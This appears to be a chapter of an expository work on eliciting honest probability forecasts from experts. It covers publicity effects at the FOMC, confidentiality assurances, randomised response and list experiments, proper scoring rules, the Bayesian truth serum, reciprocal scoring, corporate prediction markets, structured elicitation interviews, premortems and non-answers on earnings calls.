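Researchers can rarely take secrecy away from powerful people to see how they react, but *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) describes how this happened by accident at the US central bank, the Federal Reserve. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates, has 19 participants, 12 of whom vote. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the tapes were then wiped. In October 1993, while a congressman was pressing the Fed to be more open, most members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members assumed that it would do the same for future meetings. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publicity would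 produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

The committee's votes are a poor guide to what its members thought, because most of them voted with Greenspan in the end. Meade (2005) read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member had argued for a higher or lower interest rate than Greenspan proposed. Members disagreed aloud far more often than they voted against him. She mentions a similar gap in the US Supreme Court of the late 1800s, where the dissent rate was 40% in private conference votes and 9% in official decisions. The Fed's final decisions also reveal little about most members' beliefs. According to *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), the chair's preferred change in policy is reflected almost one for one in the decision, while other members' preferences have little effect.

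Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that committee members became more reluctant to disagree aloud once they knew the public would read the transcripts. In an earlier version, Meade and Stasavage (2004) report this reluctance about both the current interest rate and the committee's "bias", its leaning about future changes, which is the closest thing to a forecast in these debates. But they compared members' behaviour before and after 1993, so other changes around that time could have contributed.

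Hansen and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing newcomers with veterans. Publicity should affect newcomers more because they still have reputations to make, whereas a change in the economy gives everyone something new to talk about. The study covered 1989 to 1997, followed the 19 people who were members in October 1993, and analysed two parts of each meeting separately. Members prepare for the discussion of the economy weeks ahead, and Greenspan said little during it. In the policy discussion, he spoke first and the others had to respond.

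| Change after October 1993 | Economy, all members | Policy, all members | Economy, extra change for newcomers | Policy, extra change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | no clear change | −29% | no clear change | −52% |
| Separate statements | no clear change | −16% | no clear change | −34% |
| Numbers mentioned | +53% | +45% | +48% | +78% |

The last two columns compare a newcomer with a colleague who had 20 more years at the Fed, and all the percentages are relative to the average before the change. When Hansen and colleagues tested a false date for the change, October 1990, they found almost no such differences, which makes it more likely that publicity caused the differences after the actual change.

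In the policy discussion, newcomers asked fewer questions and tended to make a few long statements full of figures. Hansen and colleagues also used the topics each member talked about to estimate how likely that member was to be disagreeing with Greenspan. The probability of not disagreeing rose by about 3 percentage points more for newcomers than for veterans. This change is small compared with the drop in questions, and it comes from a statistical model rather than a count of actual disagreements. When they used Meade and Stasavage's classification, the difference between newcomers and veterans wasn't statistically significant.

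Publicity also seems to have made newcomers prepare better. In the discussion of the economy, they used more figures and covered a wider range of topics. Other members became more likely to take up the topics newcomers raised, by 2% to 7% within a meeting, depending on the measure. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain in preparation mattered at least as much as the loss of frankness. That may well be right for a committee whose job is to pool information. But the loss matters more to somebody who wants to know what one member really expects, because a well-prepared statement with plenty of numbers can still be guarded.

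The conformity in the policy discussion fits the experiments on accountability, because Greenspan had just told everyone his view.

The frank talk may have moved outside the meetings. Greenspan used to visit the Washington governors individually in the week before a meeting. But the regional bank presidents work in other cities, and Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects when they looked at the presidents alone.

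Members changed their behaviour even though the public wouldn't read their words for five years, so an interviewer who offers to hold back a quotation until next year may do little to reassure a nervous expert.

### When a promise of secrecy backfires

A long promise of confidentiality can alarm people who weren't worried. For *Der Einfluß von Datenschutzzusagen auf die Teilnahmebereitschaft an Umfragen*, Hippler, Schwarz and Singer (1990) wrote to residents of a German town about a survey with the harmless title "Citizen 1988". Half of the letters included a detailed assurance of confidentiality and a leaflet on data protection. Among the people the researchers could reach, 41.9% of those who received no assurance agreed to take part, compared with 22.2% of those who received the assurance and leaflet.

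An experiment with 48 students suggests why. Those who got the leaflet expected more personal and more threatening questions, apparently because they assumed the researchers had a reason to hand it out. They also thought it more likely that the wrong people would see their answers. A single sentence promising anonymity had no such effect on what students expected, although in another experiment even that sentence made students somewhat less willing to take part.

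In *Confidentiality assurances and response*, Singer, von Thurn and Miller pooled experiments and found that stronger assurances had a small, reliable benefit for sensitive data but no general benefit. People also seem to care more about what a leak would do to them than about how likely it is. According to *Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation*, information about the risk of disclosure made no difference to participation under normal conditions, but describing the possible harm did. For the spokesperson, one plain sentence about who will see her answer is probably better than a page of legal text.

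Secrecy doesn't guarantee candour. Coffman, Coffman and Ericson found that people substantially underreported both being gay and disliking gay people, even when their answers were anonymous and very private. Perhaps they didn't trust the anonymity, or they didn't want to admit these things to themselves.

Complete anonymity can also make people careless. In *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* (2012), Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues describe three studies of college students. Anonymous students sometimes reported more unflattering things about themselves, which researchers often take as a sign of honesty. But their reports were consistently less accurate, and they put less effort into answering. Hanmer, Banks and White got more accurate answers about voting by telling people that they would check the answers against public records, a method that requires knowing who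 the respondents are.

### A pseudonym with a track record

If nobody knows who gave a forecast of 40%, nobody can find out how often that person has been right, or pay them later for accuracy. A persistent pseudonym solves much of this problem. An outside organisation confirms that a spokesperson works for a train company and gives her one label, such as "Rail 17", for all her forecasts. Once the outcomes of 50 forecasts are known, anybody can check Rail 17's calibration and Brier score.

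Each person must have only one label. With 32 labels and five yes-or-no questions, the spokesperson could submit every possible combination of answers, then keep only the label with a perfect record. However, a long record under one label makes her easier to identify, because each forecast about a particular depot or union narrows down who she could be. Anyone who identifies her learns everything she has said under that label.

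### Randomised response

Researchers can also disguise the answer itself, so that it reveals little even if the respondent gives her name. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed one such method, randomised response, in 1965.

Suppose researchers survey 400 train company managers about the statement "I expect my company to cancel at least 5% of its trains in 2028." Each manager rolls a ten-sided die where nobody else can see it. If it shows 1 to 7, she says whether that statement is true of her. If it shows 8 to 10, she says whether the opposite is true of her: "I don't expect my company to cancel at least 5% of its trains in 2028." The researchers hear only "yes" or "no".

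They can still work out how many managers expect the cancellations. Call that share π, and call the chance of getting the original statement p, which is 0.7 here. Managers who expect the cancellations say yes if they get the original statement, and they make up pπ of the total. Managers who don't expect them say yes if they get the opposite, and they make up (1 − p)(1 − π). The total share who say yes, L, is therefore:

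L = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π) = (2p − 1)π + 1 − p

Solving for π gives the estimate:

π = (L + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If 42% of the managers say yes, the estimate is (0.42 + 0.7 − 1) / (1.4 − 1) = 0.12 / 0.4 = 0.30, or 30%.

A boss who overhears a yes learns fairly little from it. Managers who expect the cancellations and got the original statement make up 0.7 × 30% = 21% of the total, and managers who don't expect them and got the opposite statement make up 0.3 × 70% = 21%. So only half of the managers who say yes expect the cancellations.

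This protection makes the estimate much less precise. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(L(1 − L)/n) / (2p − 1). With 400 managers that is √(0.42 × 0.58/400) / 0.4, or about 0.062. If everybody told the truth when asked directly, the standard error would be √(0.30 × 0.70/400), or about 0.023. The researchers would need about 2,900 managers to match that precision with the die. Raising p to 0.9 would cut the standard error to about 0.030, but then 79% of the people who said yes would expect the cancellations, so saying yes would be much riskier.

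The loss of precision can still be worth it. A direct question would give a precise but wrong estimate of about 15% if half of the managers who expect the cancellations denied it.

### False positives

This method assumes that people follow the die's instructions. Suppose that none of the managers expects the cancellations, but a fifth of them are confused and answer at random. Then 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34% say yes, and the formula gives (0.34 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.4 = 10%, so the researchers would wrongly conclude that a tenth of the managers expect the cancellations.

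A newer version called the crosswise model needs no die. *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model* gives the example of two statements, "I have used cocaine" and "I was born in November or December". Respondents answer "both or neither" or "exactly one", depending on how many of the statements are true. Warner's formula still works, with p equal to the chance of a birthday in those months (about one in six) and L equal to the share who answer "both or neither". Researchers using the crosswise model have found more tax evasion, plagiarism and xenophobia than direct questions did, and many took the higher figures as a sign of honesty. But random answers would also push up the estimate for anything uncommon.

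Researchers can't tell honest answers from confused ones unless they know the truth about the respondents. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, had 6,505 people play dice games online, asked them whether they had cheated, and compared the answers with what they had done. Two variants of randomised response produced no fewer false answers than direct questions. In one, chance sometimes dictates the answer, and in the other it sometimes substitutes a harmless question. The crosswise model detected more of the cheats but also counted some honest players as cheats. Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022), in *More than random responding*, are more favourable to the crosswise model and argue that random answers don't explain all of its higher estimates. The evidence is still a weak basis for trusting the method with a question about forecasts, because nobody can check what respondents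 really believe.

### List experiments

A list experiment hides the sensitive answer in a total. Researchers show half of the managers four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work", and ask only how many are true. The other half see the same four plus the statement about cancellations. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, the difference of 0.3 means that about 30% of managers expect the cancellations. With 200 managers in each half and a standard deviation of about one in the totals, the standard error is about 0.10, even larger than with the die.

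Holbrook and Krosnick, in *Social Desirability Bias in Voter Turnout Reports*, used this method in a national telephone survey and got a significantly lower estimate of turnout than from asking directly. But *Social Desirability Strategies*, a set of course notes, describes a list experiment about voting for Donald Trump that gave nearly the same result as asking directly. The notes also warn that people who don't read a long list carefully will miscount. And if all five statements are true for a manager, answering "five" reveals that the sensitive one is true.

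### Why these methods rarely suit experts

Perhaps only a dozen people know enough about a company's trains to be worth asking. With 12 respondents and the same die, the standard error of randomised response is about 0.36, so an estimate of 30% would be consistent with almost any true share. The estimate can even be negative. If three of the 12 say yes, the estimated share who expect the cancellations is −12.5%. When the true share is 30%, the estimate is negative nearly one time in five.

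Even a precise result would be of limited use, because it only shows how many people in a group hold a view. An interviewer usually wants each expert's probability and reasons, and the chance to ask follow-up questions.

With a dozen experts, it makes more sense to have someone they all trust collect their probabilities separately and pass on only the median and the range. Their reasons are harder to keep anonymous. If the expert who said 60% talks mainly about signalling faults, and only one of the 12 is a signalling engineer, people in the industry will know who said it. The go-between can leave out the signalling faults, but they may be the most useful thing the engineer had to say.

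## Rewarding truthful answers

An expert who knows her forecast can't be traced to her may still not think it through. Paying her for accuracy gives her a reason to. It might also persuade her to say what she believes, but only if the payment follows a suitable formula.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose the train company's spokesperson believes there is a probability p that her company will cancel at least 5% of its trains in 2028, and she reports q. Her Brier score works as a penalty of (q − 1)² if it happens and q² if it doesn't, so on average she expects:

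p(q − 1)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The expert can't change the p(1 − p) part of her expected penalty, which depends only on her belief, p. The other part, (q − p)², is zero if her report, q, matches her belief and positive otherwise. If she believes the probability is 20%, she expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 20%, 0.196 for reporting 1% and 0.25 for reporting 50%.

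Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The squaring is essential because if the penalty were the distance between her report and the outcome, she would expect a penalty of 0.32 for honestly reporting 20% and only 0.20 for reporting 0%, so she would do best to deny the risk.

Some proper rules punish confident mistakes more severely than the Brier score does. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which tests AI forecasters, uses one of them alongside the Brier score. Another is the logarithmic score, which *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) relies on for honest reports. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. For the 135 shuttle flights, the average penalty is 0.078 for the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and 0.171 for management's 1 in 100,000, whereas their Brier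 scores are almost identical. The logarithmic score is therefore much better for rare disasters, although a forecaster who says 0% gets an infinite penalty if the event happens.

### The cost of contradicting an employer

The proof assumes that the spokesperson cares only about her score. Suppose her boss also dislikes any departure from the official position, o, and that his displeasure grows with the square of the gap. If she puts weight k on accuracy and weight c on staying close to the official position, she will choose q to minimise:

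k(q − p)² + c(q − o)²

At the minimum the slope is zero, so 2k(q − p) + 2c(q − o) = 0, and her best report is:

q = (kp + co) / (k + c)

Suppose an expert believes the probability is 20% and the official position is 1%. If she gives equal weight to accuracy and to pleasing her boss, she reports 10.5%. If accuracy matters nine times as much to her as pleasing her boss, she reports 18.1%, which is still a little low. If pleasing her boss matters nine times as much as accuracy, she reports 2.9%.

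These weights are invented, but a small prize probably leaves her near the last case. Suppose an interviewer promises her $1,000 minus $1,000 times her Brier score. Saying 1% when she believes 20% costs her only $36 on average, and hardly anybody would risk a job for that. A prize ten times larger would raise the cost to $361. Reducing c, for example by keeping her forecast anonymous, is probably cheaper.

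### Scoring answers that nobody can check

An interviewer cannot reward experts this year for the accuracy of a forecast about 2100, because nobody can check it yet. In 2004, Drazen Prelec, an economist and psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a method he called the Bayesian truth serum, which scores answers without knowing the outcome. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what percentage of the others will choose each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than respondents predicted.

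This can reward honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A manager who expects widespread cancellations will usually give a higher estimate of how many colleagues expect them than a manager who doesn't. She should therefore think that the average estimate is too low, and that her own answer will be more common than people predicted.

Write x for the share of respondents who actually chose an answer, ȳ for the geometric mean of everybody's predictions of that share, and y for one respondent's own prediction. Her score is:

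log(x / ȳ) for the answer she chose + α × the sum, over all answers, of x log(y / x)

The part after the plus sign rewards good predictions. It is zero if she predicts every share correctly and negative otherwise. The positive number α sets how much it counts.

Suppose a large group of managers must say whether they expect their company to cancel at least 5% of its trains. They all know that the share who privately expect this is either 60% or 20%, and before consulting their own opinions they consider the two equally likely. By Bayes' rule, a manager who expects the cancellations will put a 75% chance on the higher share, and so predict that 50% will say yes. A manager who doesn't expect them will put a 33% chance on it and predict 33%. If everybody answers honestly, the scores for the answers themselves (using natural logarithms) are:

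| True share who expect cancellations | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.34 | −0.34 |
| 20% | −0.59 | +0.24 |

Both managers do better on average by telling the truth. The manager who expects cancellations averages 0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59, or about +0.11, for "yes" and −0.19 for "no". The manager who doesn't expect them averages −0.28 for "yes" and +0.05 for "no".

Prelec's proof assumes a large group of respondents who start from the same beliefs, draw the same conclusions from the same opinion, and expect each other to answer honestly. These are demanding conditions for company spokespeople. If each expects the others to repeat the official position, the proof doesn't guarantee that honesty is the best strategy.

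Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that this whole family of methods also requires respondents to care about their average score. Many real payment schemes break this condition. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025), for instance, used a simplified truth serum and paid a $5 "honesty bonus" to the top 10% of scorers. Someone competing for that bonus may prefer a risky answer to the one with the best average score.

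### Does the truth serum work?

In a 2012 study, Prelec, Leslie John and George Loewenstein used the method to ask American psychologists about questionable research practices. They emailed 5,964 academics and got 2,155 responses, though a third of those who started didn't finish. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't pay anybody for a good score. Instead, they promised to donate to a charity of the respondent's choice, and told one group that the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were. That group got a link to Prelec's article but didn't see the formula. The control group's donation had no such condition.

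| Practice | Admitted it, control group | Admitted it, truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Excluding data after seeing how this changed the results | 38.2% | 43.4% |
| Leaving out some of the study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |
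| Leaving out some of the things measured | 63.4% | 66.5% |

Once the researchers allowed for having tested ten practices, only the increases for stopping early and for unexpected findings were clearly larger than chance would explain. Admissions tended to rise most for the practices that respondents found hardest to defend, as expected if the incentive reduced false denials. But this pattern was much weaker when data falsification, which very few people admitted, was left out.

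The truth-serum group was also asked to be truthful, so the study couldn't separate the effect of the request from that of the incentive. Since respondents didn't know the formula, they may simply have believed that somebody could detect a lie.

In *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, Fiedler and Schwarz (2015) criticised the survey's methods and its estimates of how common these practices are. They asked German psychologists whether they had ever done each thing and how often, and got far lower figures. Their results are a good reason not to conclude that most psychologists routinely do these things, but they don't explain why the two American groups answered differently.

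Later results are less encouraging. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022), in *Incentives in surveys*, tested the truth serum in a large survey on health and happiness and found that it made no difference to answers to ordinary questions. When they biased the questions by filling in a default answer, the serum made people less likely to keep the default in the happiness questions, but this seems to reflect more careful answering rather than more candour. Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, failed to replicate an earlier finding that the method changes people's answers. They also found weak evidence that predicting other people's answers affects one's own, even without the reward. Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, describe the results across economics, marketing, philosophy and psychology as mixed.

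None of these studies put anyone's job at risk. A charity donation or a few dollars may get a careless person to pay attention, but by the calculation above it shouldn't do much to make a frightened person candid.

### Predicting another group's forecast

The truth serum suits multiple-choice opinions better than numerical forecasts. For distant or hypothetical events, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes splitting good forecasters into two separate groups and paying each person according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects the others to work hard and report honestly, her best guess at the truth is also her best guess at their median.

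Karger and colleagues illustrate how rewarding forecasters for matching answers can go wrong. In their example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once everybody expects the same answer, nobody gains by changing theirs. If they know that at least one of them will always do the serious modelling, 500 million is the only answer they can all settle on, provided they all believe that careful work leads to the same number.

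Forecasters with secret information, such as a crucial article in an obscure language, do best to ignore it if the other group hasn't seen it. To address this, Karger and colleagues suggest large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. But whoever finds it also has to convince enough teammates to move the median, and outsiders can't find a company's private cancellation forecast by searching.

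The method can also reward conformity. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster cares about both the truth and matching the other group, so she reports a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects that group to say. The formula is the same as for the spokesperson, with the other group in place of her boss. If she believes 40%, expects the other group's median to be 10% and weights the two equally, she reports 25%. If she cares only about the prize, she reports 10%. In the model this does no harm because the other group is unbiased, and Karger and colleagues would recruit people with strong track records to make that assumption realistic. Two unbiased groups would be much harder to find among people who all work for train companies.

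Researchers tested the method in June 2021 on questions whose answers would be known within weeks, such as oil prices, the weather and Covid cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first competed for bonuses based on accuracy, the second competed for bonuses based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and the third had a chance of a bonus regardless of what they said. The first two groups' best guesses were about equally good, and both groups were more accurate than the third. When the researchers also scored the ranges that people gave, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

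*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this wasn't quite the method Karger and colleagues propose, because the participants were predicting an expert panel and not each other. The panel competed on actual outcomes, which gave it a reason to be right. Neither group would have that reason for a question about 2100.

In its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the 20% of superforecasters who did this best put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst 20% put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the better predictors understood their opponents' arguments better. But someone who assumes that everyone thinks as she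 does will predict the group well if her view is typical and badly if it isn't, so these figures can't show whether the better predictors had more insight or just more typical views.

### Prediction markets inside companies

A prediction market lets people bet on a forecast. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a project finishes on time and sells for 70 cents, which implies a chance of about 70%. An employee who thinks the chance is only 40% can expect to make 30 cents by selling one. If enough employees like her sell, the price falls, and management learns of their doubts without anyone having to voice them in a meeting.

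In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous conglomerate, which they identified in a 2013 working paper as Koch Industries. Ford staff bet on weekly car sales, and the market's forecasts had an average squared error about 25% lower than the official expert's. The comparison covered only 13 weeks, and a gap that large could have arisen by chance about one time in ten. Google and Koch had no official forecasts, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared the markets with estimates that in-house experts had supplied for designing the contracts. The markets beat these estimates by 27% at Google and by 8% to 9% at Koch, although the experts may not have put much effort into their estimates.

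The prizes were small. Google raffled $10,000 each quarter, Ford gave out a few $100 gift certificates, and Koch only publicised its best traders. The success of such small prizes doesn't contradict the calculation about career risks, because few people get into trouble for predicting weekly car sales. The markets may have done well by pooling what many employees knew, without uncovering anything they had been hiding.

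Google's markets on its own deadlines are a better test of candour, and their traders were too optimistic. Contracts that paid out if a project finished on time were overpriced by roughly 24 percentage points, after allowing for other pricing errors. Google's markets on product quality and demand showed no clear optimism, and neither did Koch's, which mostly concerned outside events. At Google, people working on a project and their friends were especially likely to bet on good news about it. They may have wanted to impress management, since the prices appeared on the home page of the company's internal website. But optimism also rose for a day or so after Google's share price went up, which looks more like mood than strategy. Other experienced employees had been betting against the optimism, which had largely disappeared by the end of the period studied.

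Managers don't always welcome bad news from a market. Google's traders correctly bet that the company would keep failing to hire a particular senior executive. After six quarters of failure, another executive joked to the whole company that he was outraged by the "lack of brown-nosing", and Google changed its plans and filled the post that quarter. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four other companies where senior management shut down or restricted a market after it forecast problems with a project. Managers may have disliked having their work judged early. They may also have worried about the law, because a market that predicts the failure of an important product creates inside information. Google avoided markets on topics like advertising revenue for that reason.

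Employees can now also bet on public prediction markets. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were biased in some highly consequential areas. Employers are less enthusiastic about this betting. *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets* (Parisi, 2026) reports allegations that employees of Google and the accounting firm KPMG used inside information to profit on such sites. A spokesperson who bets on her own company's cancellations may be revealing her most candid forecast, but her employer could fire her for it.

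## The interview and the handling of non-answers

Few interviewers can offer a spokesperson a bonus for accuracy, but many can get an hour of her time. In the 1970s, decision analysts at the Stanford Research Institute in California worked out how to use an interview to elicit probabilities. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, 1975) describes their practice, and *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978), written for the American defence department's research agency, sets it out in detail. The interview has five stages, and the interviewer doesn't collect most of the numbers until the fourth.

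### The Stanford interview

The interviewer starts by asking what the expert stands to gain or lose from her answer. Companies often treat a single-number forecast as a promise, so he explains that a set of probabilities commits her to nothing. If she is partly responsible for the result, they discuss causes outside her control, such as what competitors might do, so that she can mention a risk without seeming to admit a failure.

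The manual includes a sample interview, based closely on a real one, in which a salesman has to estimate the yearly sales of a new machine. The interviewer asks whether he worries that somebody will turn his estimate into a target. He doesn't, because in each of his last four years as a salesman he beat his own estimate by 400%. The interviewer asks whether that means he tends to underestimate, and he replies, "Sure, wouldn't you?" The interviewer explains that a low estimate could make this project look not worth doing, which matters to the salesman because he wants it to go ahead.

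Next, they define the quantity so that it passes the clairvoyant test. The expert chooses the units, because an unsuitable scale can distort her answer. If the interviewer asks for millions of dollars when the true figure is in billions, she will probably guess too low.

In the third stage, the interviewer draws out the expert's evidence. People often give too much weight to the latest news. Stael von Holstein and Matheson describe a company that expected high demand for a new product, then cut its forecast to low demand after a slightly unfavourable result in a test market. Such tests had predicted sales poorly in the past. The interviewer can ask the expert what she would have forecast before the news arrived, and then how far news of that kind should change her forecast.

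The interviewer also asks the train company's spokesperson to explain extreme outcomes. He might ask her to imagine that it is January 2029 and her company cancelled 12% of its trains in 2028, then ask what happened. If she describes a long strike, he learns that she had assumed there wouldn't be one when she gave her usual estimate.

The interviewer gets the numbers with a probability wheel, a disc with a blue sector and an orange sector whose sizes he can change. He asks the spokesperson whether she would rather bet that her company will cancel at least 5% of its trains in 2028 or that the pointer will land on orange when he spins the wheel. She bets on the cancellations when 5% of the wheel is orange, and on the wheel when 80% is. He adjusts the sectors until she can't choose, and if that happens at 30% orange, her probability is 30%. He then does the same for other thresholds, in no particular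 order. The wheel works best for probabilities between 10% and 90%, because people can't easily compare thin sectors. For rarer events he can use a comparison such as ten heads in a row, which has a chance of about 1 in 1,000.

The wheel might have helped Lovingood, the NASA manager who wrote "Cannot quantify", if his difficulty really was putting a number on his judgement, because he would only have had to choose between two bets.

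Stael von Holstein and Matheson advise against asking for the most likely value first, because later answers tend to stay too close to it. In experiments by Mandel, Collins and colleagues, asking for the best guess first rarely mattered, so this rule may be less important than Stael von Holstein and Matheson thought.

In the last stage, the interviewer checks what the expert's answers imply. In one example, an expert estimates how many tanks of a certain type a country will use in five years' time. Her answers give a 27% chance of 400 to 600 tanks, a 31% chance of 1,000 to 1,200, and only a 17% chance of anything in between, although that range is twice as wide as either of the others. These numbers make sense if she thinks the tank will work either only in the desert, which would mean about 500, or in the tropics as well, which would mean about 1,150. The interviewer has then learned what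 her forecast depends on. Otherwise, the low probability in the middle may be a mistake. He can also turn any of her probabilities back into a bet. If she has implied a 65% chance that sales won't exceed 1,400 units, he makes 65% of the wheel orange and sees whether she still finds it hard to choose between betting on orange and betting on sales of 1,400 or fewer.

A typical interview took 30 to 90 minutes, and in about half of them the preparation took longer than getting the numbers. The checks are good at finding confusion but much weaker at finding concealment. Because the prizes are imaginary, a spokesperson who has decided to say 5% can choose the bets that fit 5%. The manual rests mainly on its authors' consulting experience and on psychological experiments about particular biases, so it doesn't show that the full interview works better than a shorter one. In *Cognitive and Motivational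 Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015) wrote that analysts who question experts still often run into the biases they are trying to remove.

### The premortem

In a premortem, a method the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), people also explain an outcome as if it had already happened. Before a project starts, its leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed completely. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading them out.

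An engineer who says her boss's project will fail can sound disloyal. In a premortem, the boss has asked her why it might fail, so staying silent looks worse than speaking. Writing down her reasons before the discussion also keeps her from simply agreeing with whoever speaks first.

A premortem can also correct an error unrelated to loyalty. Stael von Holstein and Matheson note that planners underestimate the combined effect of many small risks because each seems too unlikely to matter. If each of ten independent events has a 5% chance of delaying a project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

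There is less experimental evidence for the premortem than its popularity suggests. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people explained an event more fully when they treated it as certain. Imagining it in the past instead of the future made little difference by itself. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 people assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than ordinary criticism or a list of pros and cons did, but this is an improvement only if they had been too confident.

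A premortem can also make failure seem too likely. According to the Stanford manual, people tend to judge an event likely when they can tell a coherent story about it, even if the story depends on several unlikely steps. The remedy is to ask for an equally detailed story in which things go well. An interviewer who wants a probability should ask for it both before and after the stories, and find out which reason changed it.

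### Interviewing powerful people

A chief executive may not have the patience to use a probability wheel. Solarino and Aguinis (2021), in *Challenges and Best-practice Recommendations for Designing and Conducting Interviews with Elite Informants*, collected advice on interviewing senior people in business. They reviewed 46 sources and wrote to 62 researchers who had recently published studies based on such interviews. Of the 37 who gave usable replies, 78% mentioned difficulty getting access and 30% mentioned difficulty getting honest answers.

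Senior people often test the interviewer before they tell her anything. One researcher wrote "Part IIA" for the law he was studying, which is correctly called "Part 2A". A law firm partner corrected him, and he felt deferential from then on. Other researchers got extra information because they seemed to know more than they did, which fits the experiments by Minson and colleagues. But some did well by presenting themselves as learners, since executives like to teach. An interviewer who wants a forecast can probably do both, by knowing the company's figures thoroughly and asking the executive to explain how they will change.

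Solarino and Aguinis recommend interviewing the most senior people late in a project, after reading the documents. The early interviews should start with people likely to challenge the interviewer's assumptions. The political scientist Lewis Dexter, whose *Elite and Specialized Interviewing* (1970) is a standard work on the subject, warned that researchers' own contacts tend to be "one's own kind of people".

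Open questions should come first. Dexter favoured letting important people explain what they think the problem is, instead of holding them to a list of questions. Aberbach and Rockman, who interviewed politicians and senior officials, found in *Conducting and Coding Elite Interviews* (2002) that highly educated people dislike choosing between fixed answers. Specific questions can follow once the executive has explained her views, much as the Stanford interviewers left most of the numbers until late. Time may run out, so it should be decided beforehand which question the interviewer must ask.

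Interviewers should also agree on the terms of quotation before the first question. Some executives test whether an interviewer will keep her word by asking her whom else she has talked to. One researcher would reply that he couldn't give any names, and found that this usually relaxed people.

If an executive recites the official position, Solarino and Aguinis recommend asking again in different words, but they warn that several questions on the same subject can make the interviewer look as if she didn't understand the first answer. She can avoid this by quoting somebody else's objection, such as "Why did the *Wall Street Journal* disagree with you?" She could ask the train company's spokesperson why the drivers' union expects a bad year. The spokesperson can then discuss the shortage of drivers without having to treat the interviewer as an opponent.

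One of the researchers found that retired executives, and managers just below the top, spoke more frankly. Others compared what executives told them with company files and the accounts of junior managers, customers and competitors. It would be revealing, for instance, if the train company had already booked twice its usual number of replacement buses for 2028.

All this advice comes from people whose interviews went well enough to publish. The survey didn't include researchers who used the same techniques and got nothing useful, and none of the respondents had tested one technique against another.

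### Non-answers on earnings calls

In January 2021 a journalist asked Gary Chase, then interim co-head of finance at Delta Air Lines, how many passengers the airline had banned for not wearing masks. He said more than 800. She asked how many of the bans dated from the past week. "A number," he answered. "Not a huge number, but a number."

*What Executives Are Really Saying When They Dodge Questions* (Overfelt, 2021) tells this story in an account of research on earnings calls, in which managers of listed companies discuss their results with financial analysts. These calls are useful for studying non-answers because so many transcripts exist. For *Non-answers during conference calls* (Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina, 2019), paid readers marked the non-answers in 1,796 randomly chosen replies. The researchers used 1,296 of these replies to write a program that searches for telltale phrases, and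 tested it on the other 500. Their error rates imply that the 500 replies contained 71 non-answers, and that the program caught 56 of them and wrongly flagged 39 ordinary answers.

They then ran it on about two million questions and answers from 2002 to 2015. It flagged about 11% of the answers, and the rate hardly changed over the years. There were three types:

| Type | Typical wording | Share of answers |
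|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "We do not disclose those numbers" | 8.2% |
| Inability | "I don't know" | 3.6% |
| Postponement | "Let's discuss it after the call" | 0.2% |

The shares add up to more than 11% because one answer can contain two types. Postponement is rare, probably because American rules forbid companies from telling selected investors what they haven't told everyone.

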